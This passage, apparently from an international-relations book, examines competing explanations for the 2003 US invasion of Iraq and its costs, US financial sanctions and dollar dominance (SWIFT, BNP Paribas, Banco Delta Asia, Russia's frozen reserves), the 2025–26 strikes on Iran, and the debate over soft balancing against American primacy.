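Historians disagree about when Bush made up his mind. Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials for his book *Confronting Saddam Hussein*, puts the decision in January 2003 and thinks Bush had sincerely tried to disarm Iraq by threatening it. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had committed itself to removing Saddam by December 2001. Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake* points out that the administration never wrote an options paper or held a National Security Council meeting on whether to invade at all. The lack of such a debate makes Mazarr's date more plausible for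 the aim of removing Saddam, though Bush may still have been unsure how and when to do it.

### What investigators found afterwards

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion. Its main report, published in the autumn of 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. The group found only a small number of old chemical shells.

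The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan to do so. Meanwhile, he wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to remain unsure what he had, which helps explain why his government had often behaved as if it were hiding weapons it did not have.

### The occupation and its costs

Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003, three weeks after the invasion began. In May the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the former ruling party from government jobs. This left hundreds of thousands of men, many of them armed, without work. An insurgency grew that summer, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. The number of American troops in Iraq peaked at about 170,000 in 2007.

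The formal occupation ended in June 2004, but American troops stayed until December 2011. They came back in 2014, when the Islamic State, which had grown out of the insurgency, seized much of northern Iraq. A small contingent was still there in 2023.

About 4,500 American troops died between 2003 and 2011. The number of Iraqi dead is much less certain. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles press and official reports, recorded about 115,000 civilian deaths from violence in those years, and it certainly missed some. Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households for a 2013 study and estimated 405,000 deaths above the normal rate up to mid-2011, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000. Their estimate includes deaths from causes such as failing health care. Liberties' *Iraq After Twenty Years* puts the Iraqi dead at more than 200,000 and the number of people displaced or driven abroad at almost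 nine million, about a third of the prewar population.

The administration had expected the war to cost about $50 billion. The Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion in spending on Iraq up to 2014. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the eventual cost at about $2.9 trillion, but that figure includes Syria and the care of veterans until 2050. Other countries had paid for most of the 1991 war, but American taxpayers and lenders paid for nearly all of this one.

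### Fear after September 2001

In Leffler's account, Bush invaded Iraq because he feared another attack. He and his advisers felt responsible for failing to prevent the September 11 attacks and would no longer tolerate a hostile dictator who might give weapons to terrorists. According to the CIA's *Review Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), Leffler also cites confidence in American power and hubris, but does not think they made war inevitable. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in 2004, praised Leffler's book in his *Book Review* as a correction to the popular story of the war.

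The timing supports Leffler. Bush had opposed nation-building in his 2000 campaign, and his administration took no serious steps towards an invasion in its first eight months. But Leffler relies heavily on interviews with officials who have good reason to say they acted from fear and wanted to avoid war. Fear of terrorism also does not explain why the administration chose Iraq, which had no part in the attacks. Iran supported more terrorist groups, and North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme.

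### The preventive-war calculation

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose theory of unipolarity predicts wars of this kind, offer an answer in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014). If a strong state can see everything a weaker rival does, the rival has no reason to start a weapons programme, because the strong state would notice and attack before it was finished. The threat of attack is enough to keep the peace. But if the rival can hide the programme, it may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is ready. The strong state knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone, and sometimes the suspicion will be wrong.

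In a simplified version of the strong state's calculation, war looks worthwhile if the chance that a programme exists and will succeed, multiplied by the loss if it does, is greater than the cost of a war to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss would be $1 trillion.

| Expected cost of war | Chance of a programme needed to justify war |
|---|---|
| $50 billion, roughly what Washington expected in Iraq | 5% |
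| $500 billion | 50% |
| $815 billion, the Congressional Research Service's count for Iraq | 82% |
| $1 trillion, General Luck's figure for Korea in 1994 | 100% |

A government demands less proof of a threat when it expects a war to be easy. The United States expected an easy war in Iraq because it had beaten the same army in 100 hours of ground fighting in 1991 and had just overthrown the Taliban in about two months. Its dominance made even a 5 percent chance that the threat was real seem enough to justify an invasion.

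It also made the inspectors' findings matter less. Suppose officials thought there was a 40 percent chance that Iraq had a programme, and that inspectors had an even chance of finding one if it existed. In 100 such cases, there would be 40 programmes, and the inspectors would find 20 of them. They would find nothing in the other 80 cases, 20 of which would have a hidden programme. Finding nothing should therefore lower the officials' estimate from 40 to 25 percent. A government expecting a $500 billion war would then hold back, because 25 percent is well below the 50 percent needed to justify it. But 25 percent is still five times the level that justifies a $50 billion war. To lower the estimate below 5 percent, the inspectors would have to be able to find at least 93 of every 100 hidden programmes.

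Vice President Cheney reportedly went further and wanted to treat even a 1 percent chance of such a threat as a certainty. At those odds, a $50 billion war makes sense only if the loss it might prevent is at least $5 trillion.

The same reasoning explains why Bush did not attack North Korea. Its artillery could devastate Seoul, so Debs and Monteiro argue that a war there would have done far more damage than one in Iraq. They also think a North Korean bomb would have changed less, since the United States already had few military options against the country.

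The calculation includes only the attacker's losses, so it leaves out the Iraqi dead. It also compares war with doing nothing, although inspections were already under way in 2003. If continuing them cost $5 billion and lowered the chance of a successful programme to 4 percent, the expected loss would be $40 billion, and the total of $45 billion would be less than the cost of even a cheap war.

### A demonstration of power

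Butt doubts that uncertainty about weapons drove the decision to invade. He objects that Debs and Monteiro rely on speeches meant to sell the war and on Condoleezza Rice's memoirs. His better objection is that the administration did little to reduce its uncertainty. It gave the inspectors little help and turned down offers that Iraq made through intermediaries, including one to let several thousand American troops or FBI agents search the country. A low threshold for war can explain why officials were unmoved when the inspectors found nothing, but not why they refused to tell the inspectors where to look.

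He thinks the United States wanted a war for its effect on others. The September 11 attacks had humiliated it, and Afghanistan was too weak an enemy to restore its reputation. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said privately that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove it was "big and strong". On 30 September he suggested to Bush that the war should produce new regimes in Afghanistan "and another key State (or two)" that supported terrorism. Aaron Friedberg, who later worked for Cheney, said part of Cheney's thinking was to restore deterrence through a "demonstration effect".

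If Butt is right, no offer from Saddam could have prevented the war, because only a victory would send the message. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, reportedly told a commander that in planning for Iraq "we cannot accept surrender". But most of this evidence comes from Rumsfeld, Feith and others around the Pentagon, and much less from Bush, who made the decision. In his introduction to a 2024 roundtable on Leffler's book, McCoy quotes Leffler's warning that Bush's advisers had different interests and gave him diverse advice.

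The desire to demonstrate American power is also hard to separate from fear, since a government can want to look strong because it feels vulnerable. Rumsfeld wanted to frighten other governments into abandoning terrorists, which would have made Americans safer.

### The spread of democracy

Other scholars, among them Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter, think the United States was trying to remake the Middle East. Bush said in February 2003 that "stable and free nations do not breed the ideologies of murder". His former press secretary, Scott McClellan, later wrote that removing the Iraqi danger was mainly a way to make the region peaceful and democratic.

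Butt replies that prewar documents usually mention a "stable, law abiding Iraq" rather than a democratic one, and that the administration began to stress democracy only once the war started. Bush's February speech, given before the invasion, is an exception. Still, Cheney and Rumsfeld had shown little interest in democracy abroad, and the administration had done little to prepare for governing Iraq. The prospect of a democratic Iraq seems to have made the war more attractive to Bush, and it became a more important justification after searchers found no weapons.

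### What evidence could settle it

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | No move to invade before the attacks; willingness to accept disarmament without war | The first is clear; the second is disputed |
| Prevention under uncertainty | Private worry about hidden weapons; serious efforts to find out; a target that is cheap to attack | Iraq looked cheap to attack; officials did little to help the inspectors |
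| Demonstration of power | Private talk of reputation; refusal of every concession | Strong evidence from the Pentagon, less from Bush |
| Democracy | Detailed plans for a democratic Iraq before the war | Speeches, but little preparation |

The most useful evidence would be a private record of what Bush would have accepted from Saddam in early 2003. If it showed that he would have called off the war in return for proven disarmament, the first two explanations would be stronger. But new documents may not end the argument. Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of the scholarship, describes how Leffler and Butt read the same letters from Blair to Bush differently. In October 2001 Blair wrote that "we need to deal with Saddam" at a later date. Butt takes this as a sign that Bush and Blair had already agreed on war, while Leffler thinks they had only agreed to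 put pressure on Iraq.

Stieb suggests that the desire for dominance helps explain why the United States chose Iraq, and that fear explains why it attacked when it did. This fits the evidence fairly well. The United States and Iraq had been in conflict since 1991, and Congress had made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, but nobody was close to invading until the September 11 attacks made Bush and his voters willing to take the risk. Officials' expectation that the war would be easy also helps explain the invasion, because it made careful proof seem unnecessary to those with either motive.

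### What unipolarity contributed

Scholars on both sides agree that the end of the Cold War was a precondition for the invasion. Iraq had been a Soviet client, and an American president in 1980 would have had to consider a Soviet response. In 2003 France, Germany, Russia and Turkey opposed the war, but none could deter the United States. Still, unipolarity permitted the invasion but does not by itself explain it, since the United States had been just as free to invade from 1991 to 2001 and did not.

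American dominance not only removed a deterrent but also led officials to underestimate how hard the war would be. According to War on the Rocks, Leffler thinks that confidence in American military power, strengthened by the quick defeat of the Taliban, helped persuade the administration to invade. That confidence was justified for the three weeks of conventional war but badly wrong for the occupation. Butt gives primacy a larger role because he thinks American leaders fought to keep it, although primacy in that sense was a strategy they chose.

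### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since attacked another state over its nuclear programme. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. On 22 June American bombers and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme.

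In February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it. On 28 February, with new talks under way, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aims included changing the regime as well as stopping Iran from getting a bomb. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. After a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, fighting resumed in July, and the war had not ended by early December. The Pentagon put its military cost at $48.3 billion by November, close to what Bush's officials had expected to spend in Iraq, but the wider economic damage was far greater.

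Iran had a real nuclear programme. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran denied wanting a weapon, and American intelligence had judged in early 2025 that it was not building one. Trump and the Israeli government were trying to remove a capability that Iran might use later, so the strikes were also preventive.

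The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then known to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan that year and has never let inspectors see it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported in November.

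Iran has also kept inspectors out of all the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's head said in June 2026 that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). They had not happened by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence how much enriched uranium it still has or whether it is trying to build a bomb.

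Debs and Monteiro warned in 2013 that a limited strike on Iran would be costly and very unlikely to end its programme. The bombing probably set Iran's enrichment back a long way, but it also caused the inspectors to lose most of their knowledge of what was left. Under Debs and Monteiro's theory, that uncertainty makes another preventive attack more likely.

Trump did not send an army to occupy Iran, which is the clearest difference from 2003. He also attacked when the American lead over China was much smaller than it had been under Bush. Stieb wondered in 2023 whether the return of several great powers would deter the United States from trying to change regimes by force. It did not in 2026. Neither Russia nor China was willing to fight for Iran, and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

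## Financial sanctions and the power of the dollar

The United States spent more than twelve years trying to weaken Saddam Hussein with a trade embargo before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Anger about what the embargo did to ordinary Iraqis pushed Western governments towards narrower penalties on particular people, companies and banks. The United States could make these penalties unusually powerful because much of the world's trade uses dollars and most large dollar payments between countries pass through banks in New York.

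### The embargo on Iraq

The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, when Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food. According to research reviewed in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), Iraq lost between $175 billion and $250 billion in possible oil sales, its output fell by roughly half, and a family's monthly food cost 250 times as much after five years. A UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine did not bring substantial relief until 1998.

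In August 1999, UNICEF's *Iraq surveys show 'humanitarian emergency'* reported that young children in southern and central Iraq were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

These figures were badly wrong. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. The 1999 survey implied that about 130 of every 1,000 children in the south and centre died before age five in the late 1990s. The later surveys put the figure for the whole country at around 40, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government, which had supplied the interviewers, rigged the results to get the embargo lifted.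 An earlier survey in Baghdad had produced an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, but many mothers did not confirm the deaths when interviewers went back.

Both opponents and supporters of the 2003 invasion used the false numbers. Tony Blair told a British inquiry in 2010 that removing Saddam had cut child mortality from 130 to 40 per 1,000.

There is no longer good evidence that the embargo killed half a million children, but the correction doesn't show that the embargo was harmless. Iraqis lived with severe shortages for years, and child mortality fell much more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries, although Saddam's wars and repression also contributed to that. Surveys can also miss deaths that happened long before the interview.

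The correction came too late to affect policy. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright about half a million dead Iraqi children, and she answered that "the price is worth it". The embargo had also enriched smugglers without toppling Saddam. Drezner describes how "smart" sanctions, such as freezing leaders' assets and banning them from travel, let the United States and Britain keep using sanctions while Russia, China and France protected their trade. By 2010 the Security Council had not imposed a full embargo for fifteen years. But the Iraq embargo had helped prevent Saddam from rebuilding his weapons programmes, which few people in Washington recognised in 2003.

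### One payment through New York

Suppose a Turkish company buys machinery from an Indian company for $1 million. Neither is American, but each company's bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank. The payment then takes four steps:

1. The Turkish company tells its bank in Istanbul to pay, and the bank takes $1 million from the company's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own jointly.
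3. The correspondent takes $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account and sends it through an American clearing system to the New York bank that serves the seller's bank in Mumbai.
4. That bank adds the money to the Mumbai bank's account, and the Mumbai bank pays the seller.

The American government can see this payment by demanding records from SWIFT or from the two New York banks. It can stop the payment at the third or fourth step, because the New York banks must obey American law whoever their customers are. Their software screens each message for embargoed countries, people and companies on the Treasury's sanctions list, and other words that suggest a link to them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in a case against a French bank.

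The United States can unilaterally change which dollar payments it allows. Until November 2008, New York banks could handle dollar payments connected with Iran if the money moved between two non-Iranian foreign banks. The Treasury then ended this "U-turn" exemption, making such payments illegal.

These rules cover only business with some American connection. If the Istanbul bank pays for Iranian oil in Turkish lira, the payment does not pass through New York. *Secondary sanctions* fill that gap by penalizing foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where no American is involved. The usual threat against a bank is to close its correspondent accounts in New York.

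Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from Iranian customers and $500 million from business that needs dollars. If the punishment for serving Iranian customers is losing a year of dollar business, a 1 percent chance of punishment cancels out the profit from Iran. The bank will probably drop its Iranian customers even if its own government wants it to keep them.

### Surveillance and exclusion

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain that a few institutions became important because businesses prefer to join networks that others already use, so a small number of hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT began in the 1970s because American and European banks did not want to depend on a rival system owned by one New York bank, and nobody designed it as a tool of foreign policy. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in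 more than 200 countries by 2016.

A government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information from whatever passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

SWIFT refused in 1992 to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. SWIFT then secretly supplied records that American investigators used to trace terrorists' money. European politicians objected when they found out, but most governments accepted the arrangement once the United States shared what it learned.

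Farrell and Newman contrast this with an older liberal view that interdependent countries are all vulnerable, so none can easily coerce the rest. They also distinguish controlling a hub from having a large market. A country that loses access to the American market can sell elsewhere, but a bank shut out of dollar payments has trouble doing business with almost anyone.

### Banco Delta Asia, 2005

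Banco Delta Asia was a small bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial rules. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused it of helping North Korea launder money and pass counterfeit dollars. *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* announced only a proposed rule, which would forbid American banks to hold accounts for the bank.

The announcement was enough to cause a run. Customers withdrew about $133 million, or 34 percent of deposits, within six days, according to a press report reposted by China Watch Canada (2017). Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, which held about $25 million. The withdrawal figures imply deposits of about $390 million, so the frozen accounts held only about 6 percent of the total. By April 2006 at least two dozen other financial institutions had cut back or ended their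 business with North Korea, according to NCNK's *In the News*, a summary by an American group that favours engagement with the country.

The pressure hurt North Korea but did not make it more cooperative at first. It stayed away from nuclear talks for more than a year and tested its first bomb in that time. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon, and Washington let Macau release the $25 million. But in March the Treasury made its rule against Banco Delta Asia final. American officials had frightened commercial banks so much that none would accept a transfer from it, and Washington struggled to keep its side of the deal. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money to Russia's central bank, which sent it on through a Russian commercial bank.

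### BNP Paribas, 2014

BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Much of this business was legal in Europe, but the payments went through New York and so broke ordinary American sanctions. Prosecutors did not need secondary sanctions.

BNP's staff knew how the New York filters worked. They left Sudanese names out of payment messages, and some of the bank's forms carried the stamp "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO". BNP's Geneva branch also used banks that belonged to neither BNP nor Sudan, which it called satellite banks. A Sudanese bank moved dollars to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Geneva, where no American could see the transfer. A day or two later, the satellite bank paid the final recipient through New York, so the payment appeared to come from the satellite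 bank.

BNP gave up the full $8.8 billion, rather than just its profits, and paid a $140 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. Regulators also barred it for a year from some dollar business, as Firstpost's *BNP Paribas agrees to pay $9 bn after pleading guilty* (2014) reported. French leaders protested that the penalty was excessive, but BNP accepted it because it could not remain a global bank without dollars.

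Other European banks became wary of doing business with Iran. After the 2015 nuclear agreement lifted many sanctions, Secretary of State John Kerry urged them to take up lawful business there, but most of the large ones still refused. Stuart Levey, who had led the Treasury's campaign against Banco Delta Asia, gave HSBC's refusal as its chief legal officer.

### Iran, 2012 and after 2018

In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The EU had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, but a US Senate committee had also voted to let the US government punish SWIFT. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil that summer, and foreign banks that handled payments for the oil risked penalties under American law. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Iran's foreign minister made lifting sanctions a condition of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

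After Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, SWIFT again cut off major Iranian banks, against the wishes of European governments. Farrell and Newman had thought the United States might struggle to use SWIFT without Europe, because SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the threat of American sanctions was enough to make it comply.

In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It would match trades so that no money had to cross Iran's border: a European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter, and an Iranian importer would pay an Iranian exporter. But Iran had little to sell Europe except oil, which INSTEX did not handle, and companies feared that the United States would punish them for using INSTEX. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

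Iran's oil exports fell even further than they had after 2012, yet Trump did not get the stricter agreement he wanted. This was probably because his demands went far beyond the limits Iran had accepted in 2015, and because he had just shown that an American president could withdraw the sanctions relief offered in return. Iran also found ways to sell oil again, mainly to small Chinese refineries that had little business in the United States to lose.

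### Russia's reserves, 2022

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, nearly half the total. A central bank keeps reserves to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. The allies also removed several large Russian banks from SWIFT.

Russia had prepared for American sanctions. At the start of 2022 it held only about 11 percent of its reserves in dollars but 34 percent in euros. This did not help, because European governments joined the United States in freezing Russia's reserves. Most of the $300 billion they froze was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, and only a few billion was in the United States, so Washington could not have frozen the full amount alone. Russia kept control of its gold, which was in Moscow, and its Chinese yuan.

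The rouble lost much of its value at first but recovered within about two months. Russia's central bank doubled interest rates and restricted withdrawals, and the allies exempted most energy payments because they feared a jump in oil and gas prices. As a result, Russia earned over $200 billion more from trade and other foreign transactions in 2022 than it spent. Its economy shrank only slightly that year and grew in 2023. The freeze deprived Russia of money it could have used later but did not stop the war.

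In December 2023 President Biden threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments.

### How often sanctions work

Successive presidents found sanctions easy to impose and hard to give up. The number of people, companies and other parties under sanctions rose from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, or about 12 percent a year, according to figures from the Treasury's 2021 review reported in Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021). By then the Treasury had added over 12,000 names and removed nearly 3,000. The war in Ukraine brought thousands more, and by most counts the total passed 15,000 in 2024.

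Researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions change a government's policy. Drezner compares several counts. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues built the first large collection of cases and judged about a third of them successful. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only five of the forty claimed successes. T. Clifton Morgan and his colleagues later built a collection that also included threats of sanctions.

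| Count | Success rate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 34% | Counts partial success, and cases where sanctions worked alongside other pressure |
| Pape | about 5% | Leaves out cases that he thinks military force decided |
| Morgan and colleagues | 30%, plus 25% that ended in a negotiated settlement | Includes threats and many minor trade disputes |

Pape's standard is too strict for a policy that governments often combine with force, but Hufbauer's credits sanctions with results that military force may have produced. Threatened sanctions also tend to work better than imposed ones, as Miller argued about nuclear programmes. Sanctions have the best chance against friendly democracies over small matters, conditions that don't apply to Iran or North Korea. Drezner found no systematic evidence that targeted sanctions change policy more often than broad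 ones. Even the broad embargoes of the 1990s on Iraq, Haiti and Yugoslavia won at least moderate concessions, though military pressure contributed to all three.

Targeted sanctions may not have solved the humanitarian problem either. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) studied 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimated that sanctions the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000) in the decade to 2021. Half the deaths they attributed to sanctions since 1970 were of children under five. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank critical of American sanctions, funded the study.

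Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in crisis, so it is hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of war or bad government. Rodríguez and colleagues used several statistical methods to do so and found that mortality rose after sanctions began rather than before. But many poor countries do not record deaths reliably, and the history of the Iraqi figures is a reason for caution about exact totals. A large harmful effect is plausible because banks that fear American penalties often refuse even legal payments for food and medicine.

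### Does use weaken the dollar?

The Treasury itself worried about overusing sanctions. In its 2021 review, it warned that rival states, and even some friendly ones, had begun to use the dollar less in cross-border payments (Orrick, 2021).

The dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves fell from about 71 percent in 2000 to about 59 percent at the end of 2021, before the freeze on Russia's reserves. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 56.7 percent, according to International Monetary Fund figures in EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The share fell by a little over half a percentage point a year before the freeze and by about half a point a year afterwards. The decline should have sped up if the freeze had frightened central banks out of the dollar. A weaker dollar also lowers the share, even if nobody sells.

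Some of the money went into currencies whose governments had joined the freeze. The euro's share of central bank reserves reached 20.6 percent in mid-2026, its highest since 2014, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). That looks more like ordinary diversification than an escape from Western sanctions.

Gold purchases are better evidence that countries fear sanctions, because no foreign government can freeze gold that a country keeps at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade. Varghese's *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide* reports that by 2026 they held more of their reserves in gold than in American government bonds. Much of that change came from the price of gold, which more than doubled after early 2022.

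Central banks' plans have changed more than their holdings. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Richard Mann, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds was the first in which more of them planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them. Only 5 percent of reserve managers were considering adding dollars, while 32 percent were considering adding gold, according to La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026). Their reasons included American tariffs and unpredictable policy as well as sanctions.

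Brad Setser and Alex Etra think the reserve figures get too much attention. Their *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) points out that the stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, while other state institutions have built up large foreign holdings. China's state banks have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and Japan's public pension fund has nearly as many as the government holds in reserves. They conclude that governments have moved their dollars rather than given them up.

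China has also built its own payment system, CIPS, which opened in 2015 and handles payments in yuan. In 2024 it processed about 175 trillion yuan, or $24 trillion. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars in New York, handles that much in under three weeks. CIPS is useful to countries that trade heavily with China, such as Russia, which now settles most of its trade with China in rubles and yuan. But a Chinese bank that uses CIPS for a Russian customer can still lose its dollar accounts if Washington finds out.

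### Why the dollar is hard to replace

Sellers want a currency they can spend anywhere. Russia sold oil to India for rupees, and by 2023 it had billions of them in Indian banks and could not find enough Indian goods to buy. With dollars, it could have bought goods from almost any country.

The alternatives to the dollar have serious drawbacks. China limits how much money people can take out of the country, and foreigners cannot be sure of getting theirs back in a crisis. The euro is easy to trade, but European governments mostly borrow separately, so no single market for their bonds is as large as the one for American government bonds. Gold earns no interest and is impractical for everyday payments. Companies also use the dollar because their customers and suppliers do, so a company gains little by switching alone.

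This is a strong argument that the dollar will remain the main world currency for some time, but a weaker one that sanctions will keep working. A sanctioned state needs only a few buyers and banks with no business in New York to lose, even if the rest of the world keeps using the dollar. In 2012 Washington cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from the US financial system for dealing with Iran. Washington could then do little more to punish the bank, which kept handling Iranian business. Each new round of sanctions gives such channels more customers.

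### China's rare earths

China has found a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets that electric motors, missiles and many other machines need. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Within weeks, some American, European and Japanese car factories stopped work because they ran out of parts.

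In October 2025 China announced a wider rule. Foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The United States had used similar rules to keep AI chips from China. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended its rule for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs. The United States also suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

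Russia and Iran had never been able to make Washington withdraw an economic restriction by threatening one of their own. China's advantage may not last as long as the dollar's, because other countries have rare earth deposits and can build refineries if they are willing to pay for them. But that takes years, and in the meantime the United States has to expect retaliation when it uses its own controls against China.

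## How other states responded and how the American lead shrank

By 2025 China was rich enough to make the United States suspend an export rule by threatening to impose its own. For most of the previous three decades no state had that much leverage, so governments that disliked American policy had to resist it in smaller ways.

Waltz and Layne had expected other powers to arm or form alliances against the United States. *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), by T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, put the American share of the world's military spending at more than 47 percent in 2004 and 2005. Yet China, Russia, India, France and Germany formed no alliance against the United States. Paul argued that none of them feared for its survival. Great powers in the past had allied against states that might conquer them, but the United States mostly attacked small states,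 and several of the five had nuclear weapons. He added that they had not raised their military spending significantly either, though China's military budget was growing by more than 10 percent in most years.

### Soft balancing or ordinary bargaining?

Paul thought these governments had turned to soft balancing instead. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, agreed and saw this as an early stage. He expected governments that had learned to cooperate against Washington to start building up arms and forming alliances if President Bush continued to fight preventive wars.

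Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, objected that Pape and Paul had not considered other motives. A government might oppose Washington to make money, to handle a regional problem, to win an election, or because it thinks an American policy is foolish. Brooks and Wohlforth would count an action as soft balancing only if the government took it because American power itself seemed dangerous. By this standard, France would be soft balancing if it opposed a war because victory would make the United States too strong for France's own safety, but not if it opposed the war because it expected more terrorism in Paris. France would vote the same way in both cases, and Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, considered the concept almost useless because the behaviour looked identical to normal diplomatic friction.

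Allies had obstructed the United States before, and nobody called it balancing. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the dollar, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam.

Brooks and Wohlforth offered a prediction that could distinguish the two accounts. If other states build up their forces because they fear American power, they should relax when the United States pulls back. If they arm because they want a say in how to deal with other dangers, an American withdrawal could make them arm faster. European governments have since raised their military spending sharply while Trump questioned whether he would defend them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also pushed them to spend more, so the test is imperfect, but the increase is the opposite of what fear of American power would produce.

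### The Security Council, 2002–03

The opposition to the invasion of Iraq is the best evidence for soft balancing. France, Germany and Russia coordinated their diplomacy for months, and on 5 March 2003 they declared that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. China took the same position the next day.

Germany opposed an invasion of Iraq largely for domestic reasons. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was losing his re-election campaign in the summer of 2002 and needed left-wing voters who opposed war. After Cheney called for preventive war in an August speech, Schröder campaigned against an invasion, said Germany would not take part even if the Security Council approved one, and won re-election.

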